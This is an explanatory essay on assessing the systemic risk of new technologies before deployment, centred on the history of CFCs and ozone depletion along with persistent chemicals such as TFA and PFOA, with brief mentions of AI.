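# Assessing Systemic Risk from New Technologies Before Deployment: Ozone, Nuclear Winter, Engineered Organisms and AI

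## What makes a harm systemic, and why must it be found before deployment?

Systemic risk from a new technology is the risk of harm that persists, reaches the whole world and is hard to reverse. Most products carry no such risk. If a car model has bad brakes, some drivers crash, the maker recalls the model and the crashes stop. Releasing first and correcting later works there because the damage is local and ends when the product is withdrawn. That approach failed for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerant and spray-can gases that thinned the ozone layer. It would not help with the after-effects of a large nuclear war, and would help little against an engineered organism that spreads in the wild. Researchers and governments now ask whether advanced artificial intelligence also poses systemic risk. Pre-deployment assessment is any study of a technology's possible harm done before the technology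 goes into general use.

Economists use "systemic risk" for the danger that the failure of one bank or market causes others to fail until the financial system stops working. This definition depends on contagion between institutions, and a crisis can fit it even if governments repair the damage within a few years. The European Union's AI Act gives the phrase a narrower legal meaning.

### Hazard, exposure and what people do not know

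Risk depends on both hazard, which is the harm a thing can do, and exposure, which is how much of it reaches what it can harm. A deadly poison in a sealed flask is a severe hazard but poses little risk because no one is exposed to it. Trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) is nearly the opposite case, with low known toxicity but widespread exposure. It is a very stable acid that forms when many refrigerants, pesticides and medicines break down. *The Global Threat from the Irreversible Accumulation of Trifluoroacetic Acid (TFA)* (Arp, Gredelj and colleagues, 2024) compiles measurements of it in rain, soil, crops, drinking water and human blood across several continents.

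The word "risk" also has a stricter sense, which the economist Frank Knight defined in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). In this sense, people face risk when they know the possible outcomes and the odds of each, as an insurer does for house fires. They face uncertainty when they know what could go wrong but not how likely it is. Ignorance is worse than either because nobody has thought of the harm, so nobody tests for it.

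Estimates of a safe level for TFA show how large uncertainty can be, even when the type of harm is known. Toxicologists estimate a concentration below which a substance should not harm an ecosystem. For TFA in fresh water, the dossier under the EU's chemicals law gives 560 micrograms per litre, while a group led by Xie, whose work Arp and colleagues review, estimated 0.12. Both figures start from tests on algae. Part of the gap comes from different test results, but more comes from the margin for missing data. The dossier's figure is its test result divided by 10, while Xie's group divided theirs by 1,000. We would be ignorant, rather than uncertain, if TFA had an effect that no standard test includes, such as one on soil life or cloud formation. Arp and colleagues cite early laboratory hints of both.

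### Persistence, global reach and hard reversibility

Persistence is how long a substance, an organism or a copy of a program remains after people stop producing it. *Changes in tropospheric air quality related to the protection of stratospheric ozone* roughly estimates the half-life of TFA salts at centuries or millennia.

Something has global reach when it turns up far from anyone who makes or uses it. PFOA, one of the per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS, a class of several thousand durable fluorine compounds), falls in rain on the Tibetan Plateau. In *Outside the Safe Operating Space of a New Planetary Boundary*, Cousins, Johansson and colleagues (2022) report a median there of 55 picograms per litre, about 14 times the level that the US Environmental Protection Agency then advised for drinking water. But that advisory was interim, and the agency's later binding limit of 4 nanograms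 per litre is a thousand times higher and well above the Tibetan figure. The measurement is therefore firm evidence of reach but much weaker evidence of harm.

A harm is hard to reverse when stopping its cause does not restore the old state within any useful time. Chemists used to expect that PFOA and related compounds would wash into the oceans and stay there, becoming ever more dilute. Cousins and colleagues point to evidence that sea spray concentrates these compounds and carries them back to land, where they enter fresh water and soil again. A short-lived cause can also do irreversible harm, as when a poison that disappears within a week wipes out a species.

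Specialists disagree about whether persistence is a hazard or an aspect of exposure. Risk assessors usually treat it as part of exposure. Scheringer and Cousins (2026), in *Is Persistence a Hazard?*, argue that it is a hazard because it follows from a molecule's structure, however people use the substance, and makes exposure longer, higher and more widespread. The usual objection is that harmless substances such as sand and water are persistent too. *Changes in tropospheric air quality* takes a similar position on trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), arguing that its persistence is no major concern because it does not react with biological molecules and people are exposed to far less than a toxic dose.

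Scheringer and Cousins respond by pointing to how safety limits have changed. In 2002 the drinking water guideline for PFOA in West Virginia was 150 micrograms per litre, and the binding US limit is now 37,500 times lower. This shows that an early limit for a persistent chemical can be far too high, but not that the limit for TFA will fall in the same way, since people remember PFOA precisely because it turned out badly. Scheringer and Cousins themselves grant that the worry is persistence combined with some adverse effect. Perhaps the safest reading is that persistence determines how much harm a mistake about toxicity will do, but not whether an assessor has made one.

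### The three conditions for a planetary boundary threat

In 2009 a group of environmental scientists proposed "planetary boundaries", limits within which human pressure should leave the Earth's main processes stable. Chemical pollution was on their list without a number. Persson, Breitholtz and colleagues (2013), in *Confronting Unknown Planetary Boundary Threats from Chemical Pollution*, argued that there are many such boundaries for chemicals rather than one, most of them still unknown. They asked what a pollutant would have to be like to cross one unnoticed. Their answer, which MacLeod, Breitholtz and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying chemicals that are Planetary Boundary threats*, turned into profiles for individual substances, has three conditions:

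1. The chemical disrupts a vital Earth process in a way that nobody yet knows about.
2. People discover the disruption only once it is a worldwide problem.
3. They cannot readily undo it.

A chemical poses a systemic threat only if its harmful effect is unknown beforehand, goes undiscovered until it is global, and lasts long after emissions stop. If the effect is known, regulators can weigh it before the chemical goes on sale, as they do with ordinary poisons. If harm shows up early around one factory or in one river, authorities can act before it spreads. If the effect fades within a season of the last emission, a late discovery means only one more season of harm. When all three conditions hold, every ordinary safeguard comes too late. Scheringer, Arp and Cousins (2026) judge in *Boundaries, Limits, Global Threats* that CFCs met all three.

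Systemic risk is a broader category than planetary boundary threats, which are lasting, global and irreversible harms that people do not know about in advance. A harm can be systemic even when everyone knows about it beforehand.

The definition is hard to apply before deployment because one of its conditions is that the effect is unknown. Once someone identifies the effect, that condition no longer holds. MacLeod and colleagues call this the hardest part of the task and recommend sorting chemicals by exposure instead, while other scientists monitor the Earth's processes.

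The dispute over TFA illustrates this difficulty. Arp and colleagues hold that TFA meets all three conditions, and their evidence on exposure is good. Arctic ice contained at most a few nanograms of TFA per litre before 1989, but 130 to 150 in layers from 2015 and 2017. The amount falling in rain and snow over Germany roughly tripled between the mid-1990s and 2019. For the unknown effect, they argue partly that concentrations in some places already exceed known safety thresholds. But those thresholds concern effects that toxicologists do test for, so exceeding them counts as ordinary risk. That leaves the possibility of an effect nobody has looked for, which exists for any chemical. It matters more for TFA only because so much TFA is accumulating and it is hard to remove.

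### The arithmetic of accumulation

A simple model shows how much difference persistence makes. Call the total amount in the environment M, the amount added each year E and the mean lifetime T, in years. If a fixed fraction 1/T of the stock disappears each year, then

dM/dt = E − M/T

Atmospheric scientists call this a one-box model, and it is standard teaching material at, for instance, the University of Washington and Lund University. Starting from nothing, with constant emissions, the stock after t years is

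M(t) = E × T × (1 − exp(−t/T))

so it climbs towards E × T and levels off there. Once emissions stop, the stock that has built up shrinks by the factor exp(−t/T).

The IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, gives mean lifetimes of about 10 years for methane, 100 for nitrous oxide and 10,000 for hexafluoroethane, an industrial gas. The other columns below follow from the two formulas, assuming emissions of 1,000 tonnes a year.

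| Gas | Mean lifetime | Stock in the long run | Time to come within 5% of it | Share left 50 years after emissions stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An imaginary short-lived gas | 1 year | 1,000 tonnes | 3 years | practically none |
| Methane | 10 years | 10,000 tonnes | 30 years | 0.7% |
| Nitrous oxide | 100 years | 100,000 tonnes | 300 years | 61% |
| Hexafluoroethane | 10,000 years | 10 million tonnes | 30,000 years | 99.5% |

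Suppose people notice the harm after 50 years of steady emissions. If the gas lasts one year, the amount in the air stopped growing decades ago, so whatever harm it does at that rate of use is already visible, and a ban removes the gas almost at once. If it lasts 100 years, the amount in the air is only 39% of the level it would eventually reach. Producers must cut emissions by 61% just to stop it rising. Even if they stop emitting, it takes another 69 years to halve.

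A harm can go unnoticed for a long time. Scheringer and colleagues report that PFOA was officially identified as a human carcinogen in 2024, 75 years after it entered the market. Official recognition usually comes after the first detectable harm, so 75 years is an upper limit on the effect's latency, the time between the first exposure and the first detectable harm. The stock of PFOA was building up throughout that period.

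The model is crude. Carbon dioxide, for example, has no single lifetime, because several processes on land and in the ocean remove it at very different speeds. According to the IPCC, about half of a large pulse disappears within a few decades, but 15 to 40% is still in the air after 1,000 years. The model fits anything that reproduces even less well. An organism, or a program that copies itself, can add to M after its makers have cut E to zero, and M will grow if copies appear faster than they disappear.

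### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people could change it cheaply, but they cannot foresee its harms well enough to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, industry and daily life depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge was writing about social consequences of every sort, but the dilemma is most severe when harm is global and lasting, because even a successful late change does not remove what has already accumulated.

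There is plenty of evidence for the late half of the dilemma. In the 1960s, 77% of the bromine used in the United States went into leaded petrol. As leaded petrol disappeared, producers moved the bromine into flame retardants. In *Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities*, Persson, Carney Almroth and colleagues give this as an example of industrial lock-in. In the Netherlands, the infrastructure ministry ruled in 2018 that excavated soil could contain no more than 0.1 micrograms per kilogram of PFOA or of the related chemical PFOS. Ordinary soils around the world already contained more than that. As Cousins and colleagues recount, 70% of building projects that involved moving soil stopped, the builders protested, and the government relaxed the limit.

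The early half is less secure, because people can often foresee that something will persist when they cannot foresee what harm it will do. Scheringer and colleagues quote a 1972 warning by the biochemist Goldman, who had studied how enzymes break the bonds between carbon and the halogens. He judged that fluorocarbons were at least a potential threat to the environment because the carbon–fluorine bond is stable and their use was growing, though he could not have said what they would do.

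Collingridge himself gave the main reply to the dilemma. Since forecasts will fail, people should prefer technologies that they can still correct after discovering a mistake, which means designs whose errors show quickly, cost little and leave room for alternatives. Green chemists have a version of this in "design for degradation", the principle that a substance should break down into harmless products once it has done its job. Scheringer and Cousins support the principle but note that manufacturers often stand in its way, because they want durability and build in persistence on purpose. Correctable designs also help only if somebody notices the error, and a long latency delays that. Assessors may therefore not need to predict every harm, but they still need to find out, before a technology is released, whether anyone could reverse the release.

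Refusing everything that nobody fully understands would also avoid the dilemma. Some scientists have in effect set the planetary boundary for synthetic substances at zero for this reason. Jahnke, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities*, object that societies depend on too many such substances for zero to be attainable or even desirable. Their objection is reasonable, given the estimated 350,000 chemicals and mixtures on the market, but it leaves open how much evidence should be enough to hold a substance back.

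### First exposure and deployment

The danger from a technology often begins before deployment, the start of general use. First exposure is when the technology can first affect the world outside its makers' control. The first nuclear explosion was a test in New Mexico in July 1945, three weeks before the attack on Hiroshima. A chemical plant can pollute a river even if its product is never sold. Near a factory in southern France that makes TFA and related compounds, Arp and colleagues cite river concentrations of up to 7,500 micrograms per litre, about 5,000 times the median in one survey of German drinking water. An AI model with a network connection can act on other people's computers while its developer is still testing it.

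People can assess a technology before it is created, before it is first exposed to the outside world, or before it enters general use. Before creation, they have only theory, calculation and the record of similar technologies, but they can still decide not to build it. Once it exists, they can experiment on it in a laboratory or on a closed network, provided the containment holds. After first exposure, they can observe it in a field trial or with a limited group of users. This evidence is the most realistic, but people outside the project bear part of the risk of collecting it.

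The longer a technology's effects can last, the earlier it needs to be assessed. A pesticide that breaks down within a week can go to a field trial, because the effects of most mistakes will end within that week. A field trial of an organism that reproduces may already amount to a release, because the organism can keep multiplying after the trial ends.

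## Why was the damage to the ozone layer not foreseen, and what revealed it?

The makers of CFCs assessed them before selling them. Household refrigerators of the 1920s ran on gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which leaked. Visionlearning's *Scientific Research* describes the refrigerants of the time as flammable, corrosive and toxic, sometimes fatally so. In 1930 Thomas Midgley, a General Motors chemist, showed the American Chemical Society a replacement, dichlorodifluoromethane, now known as CFC-12. He breathed in a lungful without harm and blew it over a lit candle, which went out.

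Underwriters' Laboratories, a US organisation that tests products for safety, later ran more systematic tests. It exposed guinea pigs to the common refrigerants for up to two hours and ranked the gases by how much of each it took to injure the animals. It put CFC-12 in the safest group, for gases that did no apparent harm even when they made up a fifth of the air.

Both tests were accurate, but they covered only the danger to people in the same room as a leaking machine. Nobody studied what happened to the gas once it got outside. CFC-12 does not burn or poison because it hardly reacts with anything, and for the same reason nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks it down. By 1968, according to Visionlearning, manufacturers were selling 2.3 billion CFC spray cans a year, and each released its gas straight into the air.

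Mégie (2006), in *From Stratospheric Ozone to Climate Change*, argues that precaution was practically impossible when CFCs came onto the market, because scientists did not work out what keeps the ozone layer in balance until the end of the 1960s. He is right that chemists could not have foreseen the harm, but a chemist in 1930 could still have asked how long such an unreactive gas would last in the atmosphere.

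### Lovelock's measurements

James Lovelock, an independent British scientist, built a detector that could pick out a few molecules of a chlorine compound among a trillion molecules of air. In 1971 he took it on the research ship *Shackleton* from England to Antarctica. Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, recounts that Lovelock found CFC-11, a common spray-can gas, in every air sample he tested, at about 70 parts per trillion in the northern hemisphere. This meant that roughly all the CFCs ever produced were still in the air (Physics Today, 1995). The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Ozone-depleting chemicals detected by scientists in the atmosphere in 1951* has since reported evidence of the gases two decades before the voyage.

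Lovelock thought CFCs would be useful for tracking the movement of air and water. In 1973, in *Halogenated hydrocarbons in and over the Atlantic*, he and two colleagues wrote that the presence of CFCs was "no conceivable hazard". This was reasonable as a claim about poisoning, since guinea pigs in tests had breathed a closely related gas at about three billion times the concentration over the Atlantic. Lovelock had measured exposure very well, but he judged the hazard only by the risk of poisoning, because nobody had tested for any other kind of harm.

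### Where does the gas end up?

F. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, had spent most of his career on radioactivity. When he heard of Lovelock's results, he wondered whether chemists knew enough to predict what would eventually happen to such a molecule. Mario Molina, who joined his group in 1973, chose this question from several possible topics. Neither man had worked seriously on the atmosphere before.

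They first looked for a "sink", the chemists' word for a process that removes a substance, in the lower atmosphere and found none. Sunlight breaks up coloured gases such as chlorine, but CFCs are colourless and let visible light through. Rain washes out gases that dissolve easily, such as hydrogen chloride, but CFCs barely dissolve. Hydroxyl, a highly reactive fragment of the water molecule, attacks almost any compound with a carbon-hydrogen bond, but CFC-11 and CFC-12 contain no hydrogen. The oceans did not seem to absorb much, and there was no sign that living things did.

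If nothing removes a gas from the lower atmosphere, some of it eventually reaches the stratosphere, the layer from roughly 15 to 50 kilometres up that contains most of the world's ozone. There, ultraviolet light with a wavelength below about 220 nanometres can split a CFC molecule, releasing a chlorine atom. Oxygen and ozone absorb nearly all of this light above 25 kilometres, so CFCs break up mainly above that height. Because only a tiny share of the air is that high at any moment, Molina and Rowland calculated that an average molecule would survive for 40 to 150 years.

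In the early 1970s, the air held about five years' worth of CFC production at the rate of the time. The one-box model shows that, with CFC lifetimes of 40 to 150 years, this stock would level off at 8 to 30 times that size even if production stayed at that rate. Molina and Rowland gave a range of 10 to 30 times.

They could have stopped there, since they now knew where CFCs end up. Instead they asked what happens to the chlorine. At 30 kilometres a chlorine atom is about 1,000 times more likely to react with ozone than with methane, the main alternative. Two reactions then follow:

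Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first, the chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, chlorine monoxide gives that oxygen atom to a free one, and the two form ordinary oxygen. The overall result is

O₃ + O → 2 O₂

Each cycle removes an ozone molecule and a free oxygen atom that could have formed another, and leaves the chlorine atom free to react again. Rowland estimates that each chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules, with industry releasing around a million tonnes of CFCs a year. A chlorine atom stops only when it forms a more stable compound, such as hydrogen chloride, that sinks into the lower air and rains out. Even then, hydroxyl can react with the hydrogen chloride on the way down and free the chlorine again.

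Molina and Rowland published the argument in *Nature* in June 1974. They warned that any effect on ozone would keep growing for some time after it appeared, because CFCs take years to reach the stratosphere. Much of their reasoning could be checked quickly. In 1975 two research groups used balloons to collect air from the stratosphere and found that the amount of CFC-11 fell with height almost exactly as Molina and Rowland had calculated. By 1995, comparisons of total releases with the amount left in the air gave lifetimes of 50 years for CFC-11 and 102 years for CFC-12, both within their original ranges.

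They found the harm without looking for it. They traced a long-lived substance until it broke down, and then did the same for the breakdown products. This was unusual. Schulz (1975), in *Synthetics, Latent Risks and Governmental Response*, estimated that chemists invented about 250,000 artificial compounds a year. No law then required anyone to ask where those compounds would end up.

### The study of supersonic aircraft

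American scientists were meanwhile assessing a threat to ozone before it existed. In the late 1960s the US government was funding the development of a supersonic airliner that would cruise in the stratosphere. Paul Crutzen, a Dutch atmospheric chemist, showed in 1970 that nitrogen oxides destroy ozone in a cycle like the one above, with nitric oxide in place of chlorine. Jet engines emit nitrogen oxides, and Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, calculated in 1971 that the exhaust of a large fleet might halve the ozone layer.

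Johnston told Physics Today that Congress had already decided against the aircraft by the time he finished his study, so his warning did not stop it. But other countries were building supersonic airliners, and the US Department of Transportation set up the Climatic Impact Assessment Program, which ran from 1971 to 1974. Its scientists measured the composition of the stratosphere, chemists determined the speeds of the important reactions, and modellers combined the results to calculate how a fleet would affect the stratosphere. It was a large-scale pre-deployment assessment of a technology that ended up being little used.

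Molina and Rowland also relied on the research on aircraft. It gave them some of their figures for how fast air mixes upwards and let them compare chlorine directly with nitrogen oxides. They calculated that CFC production at the 1972 rate would eventually release 50 million chlorine atoms a second above each square centimetre of the Earth's surface. Other scientists had already estimated that nitric oxide released by aircraft at the same rate would remove 6% of the ozone. The slow step of the chlorine cycle runs about six times faster than the matching step for nitrogen. Without the aircraft research, Molina and Rowland could still have found the chlorine cycle, but they would have had trouble saying whether it mattered.

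A second assessment also helped. NASA was planning the Space Shuttle, whose booster rockets would leave hydrogen chloride in the stratosphere. In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, who were studying chlorine from volcanoes and these rockets, described the chlorine cycle before Molina and Rowland did. They identified the right reaction, but the chlorine sources they considered were much too small. The Shuttle was a new project whose environmental effects were being assessed, whereas spray cans had already been on sale for decades.

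Johnston might best be described as having identified a real effect of aircraft on ozone, though the first estimates of its size were far too high. Mégie goes a little too far in writing that the danger later proved scientifically unfounded. In 1977 Carleton Howard and Kenneth Evenson measured a key reaction between nitric oxide and hydroperoxyl, a relative of hydroxyl, and found it much faster than modellers had assumed. With the new figure, the calculated damage from aircraft almost vanished. Later revisions brought some of it back, and in 1999 the IPCC put the ozone loss from a fleet of 1,000 supersonic aircraft at about 1% over the northern middle latitudes in summer.

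### Forecasts that kept moving

The same laboratory results changed the forecasts for CFCs. In four reviews between 1976 and 1984, the US National Academy of Sciences estimated how much of the world's ozone would eventually disappear if CFC releases continued at about 1970s rates.

| Academy report | Estimated eventual loss | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | about 7% | Chemists had realised that chlorine nitrate, a compound of chlorine monoxide and nitrogen dioxide, keeps some chlorine out of action |
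| 1979 | about 16% | The faster hydroperoxyl reaction implied more hydroxyl, which frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride |
| 1982 | 5 to 9% | New measurements implied less hydroxyl |
| 1984 | 2 to 4% | Further revisions of reaction speeds |

By 1984, anyone who followed these reports would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway had restricted CFCs in spray cans in the late 1970s, and they faced little pressure for further restrictions. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) dates the first clear signal for action on CFCs to 1974, 13 years before governments agreed on worldwide limits in the Montreal Protocol.

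All four estimates were based on the same list of reactions. The Academy's ranges reflected uncertainty about the speed of each reaction, and revising the speeds could not reveal that a reaction was missing from the list.

### The hole over Halley Bay

The British Antarctic Survey had been measuring ozone at Halley Bay, on the Antarctic coast, since the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58. Its instrument, which Gordon Dobson designed in the 1920s, compares the intensity of two ultraviolet wavelengths in the sunlight that reaches the ground. Ozone absorbs one and barely affects the other, so the ratio gives the total amount of ozone overhead. The world average is about 300 Dobson units.

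October ozone averages at Halley Bay were 300 to 320 Dobson units in the 1960s. They began to fall in the late 1970s and were below 200 in 1984. Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey published these figures in May 1985 and suggested that CFCs were the cause. According to the Nobel Prize's *Press release*, the loss was at times far greater than expected from earlier calculations of the CFC effect.

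Other scientists proposed that a change in winds had moved the ozone, or that natural nitrogen oxides had destroyed it. Some pointed out that the spring stratosphere had become colder. But the cooling came after the ozone loss, because with less ozone to absorb sunlight, the air warmed more slowly.

Flights from southern Chile in 1987 provided the most direct evidence. On 23 August, as the sun was returning, a research aircraft found very high levels of chlorine monoxide inside the polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates Antarctic air in winter. The ozone was still there. By 16 September about two-thirds of it had gone, and along the flight path ozone was low wherever chlorine monoxide was high. The theories about wind and nitrogen did not predict this pattern.

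Crutzen (2004), in *The Ozone Hole*, lists five conditions, all of which had to hold at once:

1. The air cools below about −80 °C, so that cloud particles of nitric acid and water form. They take up the nitrogen oxides that would otherwise tie up chlorine.
2. Hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which ignore each other as gases, react on the surface of these particles and release chlorine gas.
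3. Sunlight returns in spring and splits the chlorine gas into atoms.
4. The atoms destroy ozone in a different cycle, in which two chlorine monoxide molecules combine and sunlight breaks up the pair. This cycle needs no free oxygen atoms, which are scarce at that height.
5. The vortex holds the air in place while more air sinks into it from above, bringing chlorine that sunlight has already freed from CFCs.

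The fourth condition also explains why the hole opened so abruptly. Two chlorine monoxide molecules have to react with each other, so the rate of ozone loss rises with the square of their concentration. Crutzen calculates that with six times the natural amount of chlorine, ozone disappears 36 times as fast. Extra chlorine therefore had little effect here in the 1950s but a large one by the 1980s.

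The missing reactions occur on the surface of cloud particles. They were an omitted pathway, a route to harm that an assessment never examined. Molina and Rowland acknowledged in 1974 that their calculations covered only reactions between gases, and that chemists knew practically nothing about how chlorine behaves on particles in the stratosphere. Parts of the explanation appeared before the hole was public knowledge. Rowland's references include satellite sightings of polar stratospheric clouds from 1982 and a talk that he and Haruo Sato gave in 1984 on surface reactions. But most forecasts came from models that treated the whole atmosphere as a single average column of air. Such a column has no polar winter, so these models could not have predicted a hole even if they had included the right reaction.

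Given the five conditions, Crutzen finds it unsurprising that nobody predicted the hole. He has a good case about that particular event. But anyone who quoted the Academy's percentages could have given a weaker warning, that the figures assumed an atmosphere without particles.

Averaging also hid losses at northern stations. In 1985 the standard analyses of their ozone records showed no significant decline. Neil Harris and Rowland then split the record from Arosa in Switzerland, which began in 1931, into 12 separate series, one for each month. They found that ozone had fallen in several autumn and winter months since 1970. An international panel later found winter losses at all 18 northern stations with records long enough to test.

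### Did computers throw away the satellite readings?

A ground station found the ozone hole first, even though NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been mapping ozone over the whole planet since late 1978. As the story is usually told, NASA's software rejected the low readings as errors, and the agency discovered the hole only when it went back to the discarded data.

Pawan Bhartia and Richard McPeters, two of the NASA scientists who handled the readings, have given a different account. The software marked values below 180 units as suspect, because nobody had ever recorded so little ozone, but it kept them. In 1984 the team noticed a cluster of marked readings over Antarctica from the previous October. The team compared them with readings from the ground station at the South Pole, which were about 300 units, and suspected a fault in the satellite instrument. The station's figures later turned out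 to be wrong. The team had already submitted a summary of its findings to an August 1985 conference when Farman's paper came out that May.

Rowland does not discuss the matter in his lecture, but his figures fit this version. The lowest October values in the satellite maps were 250 units in 1979 and 175 in 1983, so the readings would have fallen below 180 at about the time when Bhartia and McPeters say the cluster appeared. Rowland also showed maps for both years, which he could not have done if NASA had erased the data.

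The low readings were not deleted, as the popular story claims, though the story is partly right about the delay. The limit of 180 units was based on past experience, so the readings that departed most from that experience were marked as doubtful. A second instrument delayed the team more because its readings were wrongly high. Farman's group had the advantage of nearly 30 years of readings from one place and people who knew the instrument well.

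### When could anyone have seen the first loss?

The Halley Bay record shows when people noticed the damage. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* (Guan, Santer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that if today's satellites had been in orbit since 1950, people could have noticed it in 1957, about 30 years before the hole was discovered.

Any such search is difficult because ozone varies naturally with the weather, El Niño and volcanic eruptions. To measure that variation, the team ran one model of climate and chemistry 16 times. The runs differ only in their starting conditions, so the differences between them show how much ozone fluctuates naturally, as Guan explains in *Human influence on the ozone layer detectable by the 1960s*. All the runs share the response to outside causes, including industrial chemicals. The team also used 19 runs from an international collection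 of models. Its data on the chemicals came from industry's production figures and, for carbon tetrachloride, from traces in polar ice, according to MIT News' *Scientists find ozone depletion began decades before discovery of ozone hole*.

The researchers then compared the human effect with natural variation at each height and latitude. The human effect first stood out in the upper stratosphere over the tropics. Ozone losses were larger nearer the poles, but natural variation there was larger still. To take invented numbers, a 1% loss where ozone normally varies by 0.3% is easier to detect than a 5% loss where it varies by 10%.

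The cause was also a surprise. CFC emissions were still small in 1957, but industry had used carbon tetrachloride, which has four chlorine atoms per molecule, for dry cleaning and degreasing since the 1930s. The ice shows its concentration in the air rising by the 1940s. Regulators in many places eventually restricted it because it is toxic to people, so an ordinary health test did identify it as harmful, though for a reason unrelated to ozone and after the damage had begun.

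The date comes from simulations, because nobody was measuring ozone at that height with nearly enough accuracy. It therefore depends on how well the models reproduce natural variation and on estimates of past emissions. Guan's summary, written before publication, gives about 1959. A shift of a few years would not affect the main result, that the loss began well before CFCs became common.

The finding supports monitoring, but a programme has to watch places where natural variation is small, and these may be far from where the damage is worst. The instrument at Halley Bay was already working in 1957, but it measured total ozone, about 80% of which lies below 30 kilometres, so a small loss higher up would hardly have changed the reading. Monitoring also has to begin before the substance spreads, so that there is a record of the undisturbed state for comparison. Even then, detecting a loss would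 not have explained it. Nobody knew of the chlorine cycle in 1957, and scientists who saw a faint dip over the tropics might well have blamed the instrument, as NASA's team did in 1984 with a far larger dip.

Susan Solomon, who led the 2026 study and two of the Antarctic expeditions, says that people should keep checking that the atmosphere recovers as expected now that they have phased these chemicals out. MIT EAPS's *Tracing persistent ozone-depleting emissions to their source* reports that carbon tetrachloride still reaches the stratosphere, although countries have phased out its production for most uses since 2010. Meanwhile, the satellites that measure ozone at different altitudes are wearing out. NASA planned to retire Aura, one of the most important, by the middle of 2026.

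### How much was luck?

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated a world without controls, using a model that coupled chemistry to climate and letting emissions of ozone-destroying gases grow by 3% a year. The simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The polar holes lasted all year. In the tropics, ozone in the lower stratosphere held steady until about 2053 and then fell almost to nothing within five years, because the air had become cold enough for the reactions that make the Antarctic hole. Sunburning radiation in the northern summer more than doubled.

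The assumption of steady growth is the weak point, because people would surely have reacted before 2065. But the CFCs already in the atmosphere would have taken decades to decline, and the tropical collapse would have come with little warning. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, as *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) points out, so the same emissions would have added to global warming.

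Mégie considered the opposite case, in which governments acted sooner, halving CFC production in 1978 on the strength of the theory alone and halving it again about ten years later. Chlorine in the stratosphere would then have levelled off in the early 1990s at 1.9 parts per billion, just under the 2 parts at which the hole appeared. He put the extra cost at around 10% of what the world actually spent on replacing the chemicals. By his figures, though, the hole would probably still have appeared later unless producers had cut again. He gives a long-run chlorine level of 9 parts per billion for the production rate after the first cut. In a one-box model, halving emissions halves the man-made stock, which would still leave nearly 5 parts in total.

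Farman (1990), in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, wrote that the world had come through "by good fortune rather than good judgement". He added that nobody had died or come to harm, which was too hopeful, because the European Environment Agency expected some thousands of additional skin cancers over the following 50 years. But his point about fortune is easy to understand. According to the book that contains Crutzen's account of the hole, scientists had already studied supersonic aircraft, the British had kept up their Antarctic measurements for decades, and few people live under the region of greatest loss.

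In his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs*, Crutzen (1995) saw a larger piece of luck in industry's use of chlorine rather than bromine. Nobody had considered the ozone layer when choosing chlorine. In the stratosphere, chlorine spends most of its time in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do no harm to ozone, and it takes polar clouds to release it in bulk. Bromine's equivalents form less readily and break down quickly in sunlight, so bromine can destroy ozone without them. Crutzen rated bromine almost 100 times as dangerous to ozone as chlorine, atom for atom. He concluded that bromine compounds in the same role would have produced an ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause or had the instruments to measure it.

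## Can a substance be screened for global harm before it is sold?

Before a substance is sold, chemists can estimate how long it will last and how far it will travel, but they cannot test for a harm that nobody has thought of. MacLeod and colleagues (2014) therefore advised sorting chemicals by exposure while also monitoring vital Earth processes. Two of their conditions for a planetary boundary threat, late discovery and poor reversibility, depend largely on exposure. A gas that mixes through the whole atmosphere leaves no clean region for comparison, which can delay discovery, and if it lasts a century, nobody can take it back once the harm is found.

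An unknown effect is much harder to screen for, because a laboratory has to choose what to measure. Cousins, Ng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Why is high persistence alone a major cause of concern?* that the number of possible effects is infinite. Some effects also appear only under conditions that no routine test reproduces. CFC-12, for instance, does not destroy ozone in a flask at ground level.

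Exposure-based screening flags substances based on how long they last and how far they spread. It does not identify what harm they do. Scientists who monitor Earth processes can then measure the flagged substances, and their monitoring may catch a harmful substance that the screening let through.

### The thresholds in law

Governments already screen for persistence, usually together with other properties. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty adopted in 2001, restricts persistent organic pollutants such as the insecticide DDT. Its *Information Requirements and Screening Criteria* cover persistence, bioaccumulation, long-range transport and adverse effects, and a new candidate must meet all four. The EU's chemicals law, REACH, has one class for substances that are persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT) and another for those that are very persistent and very bioaccumulative (vPvB).

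| Property | Stockholm Convention | EU: PBT | EU: vPvB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life in water | over 2 months | over 40 days (fresh water) or 60 days (sea) | over 60 days |
| Half-life in soil | over 6 months | over 120 days | over 180 days |
| Half-life in sediment | over 6 months | over 120 days (fresh water) or 180 days (sea) | over 180 days |
| Bioconcentration factor | over 5,000 | over 2,000 | over 5,000 |
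| Long-range transport | measurements far from the source, or models; half-life in air over 2 days if it travels mainly by air | no test | no test |
| Harm | evidence of harm, or toxicity data that point to it | for example, long-term harm to aquatic life below 10 micrograms per litre | no test |

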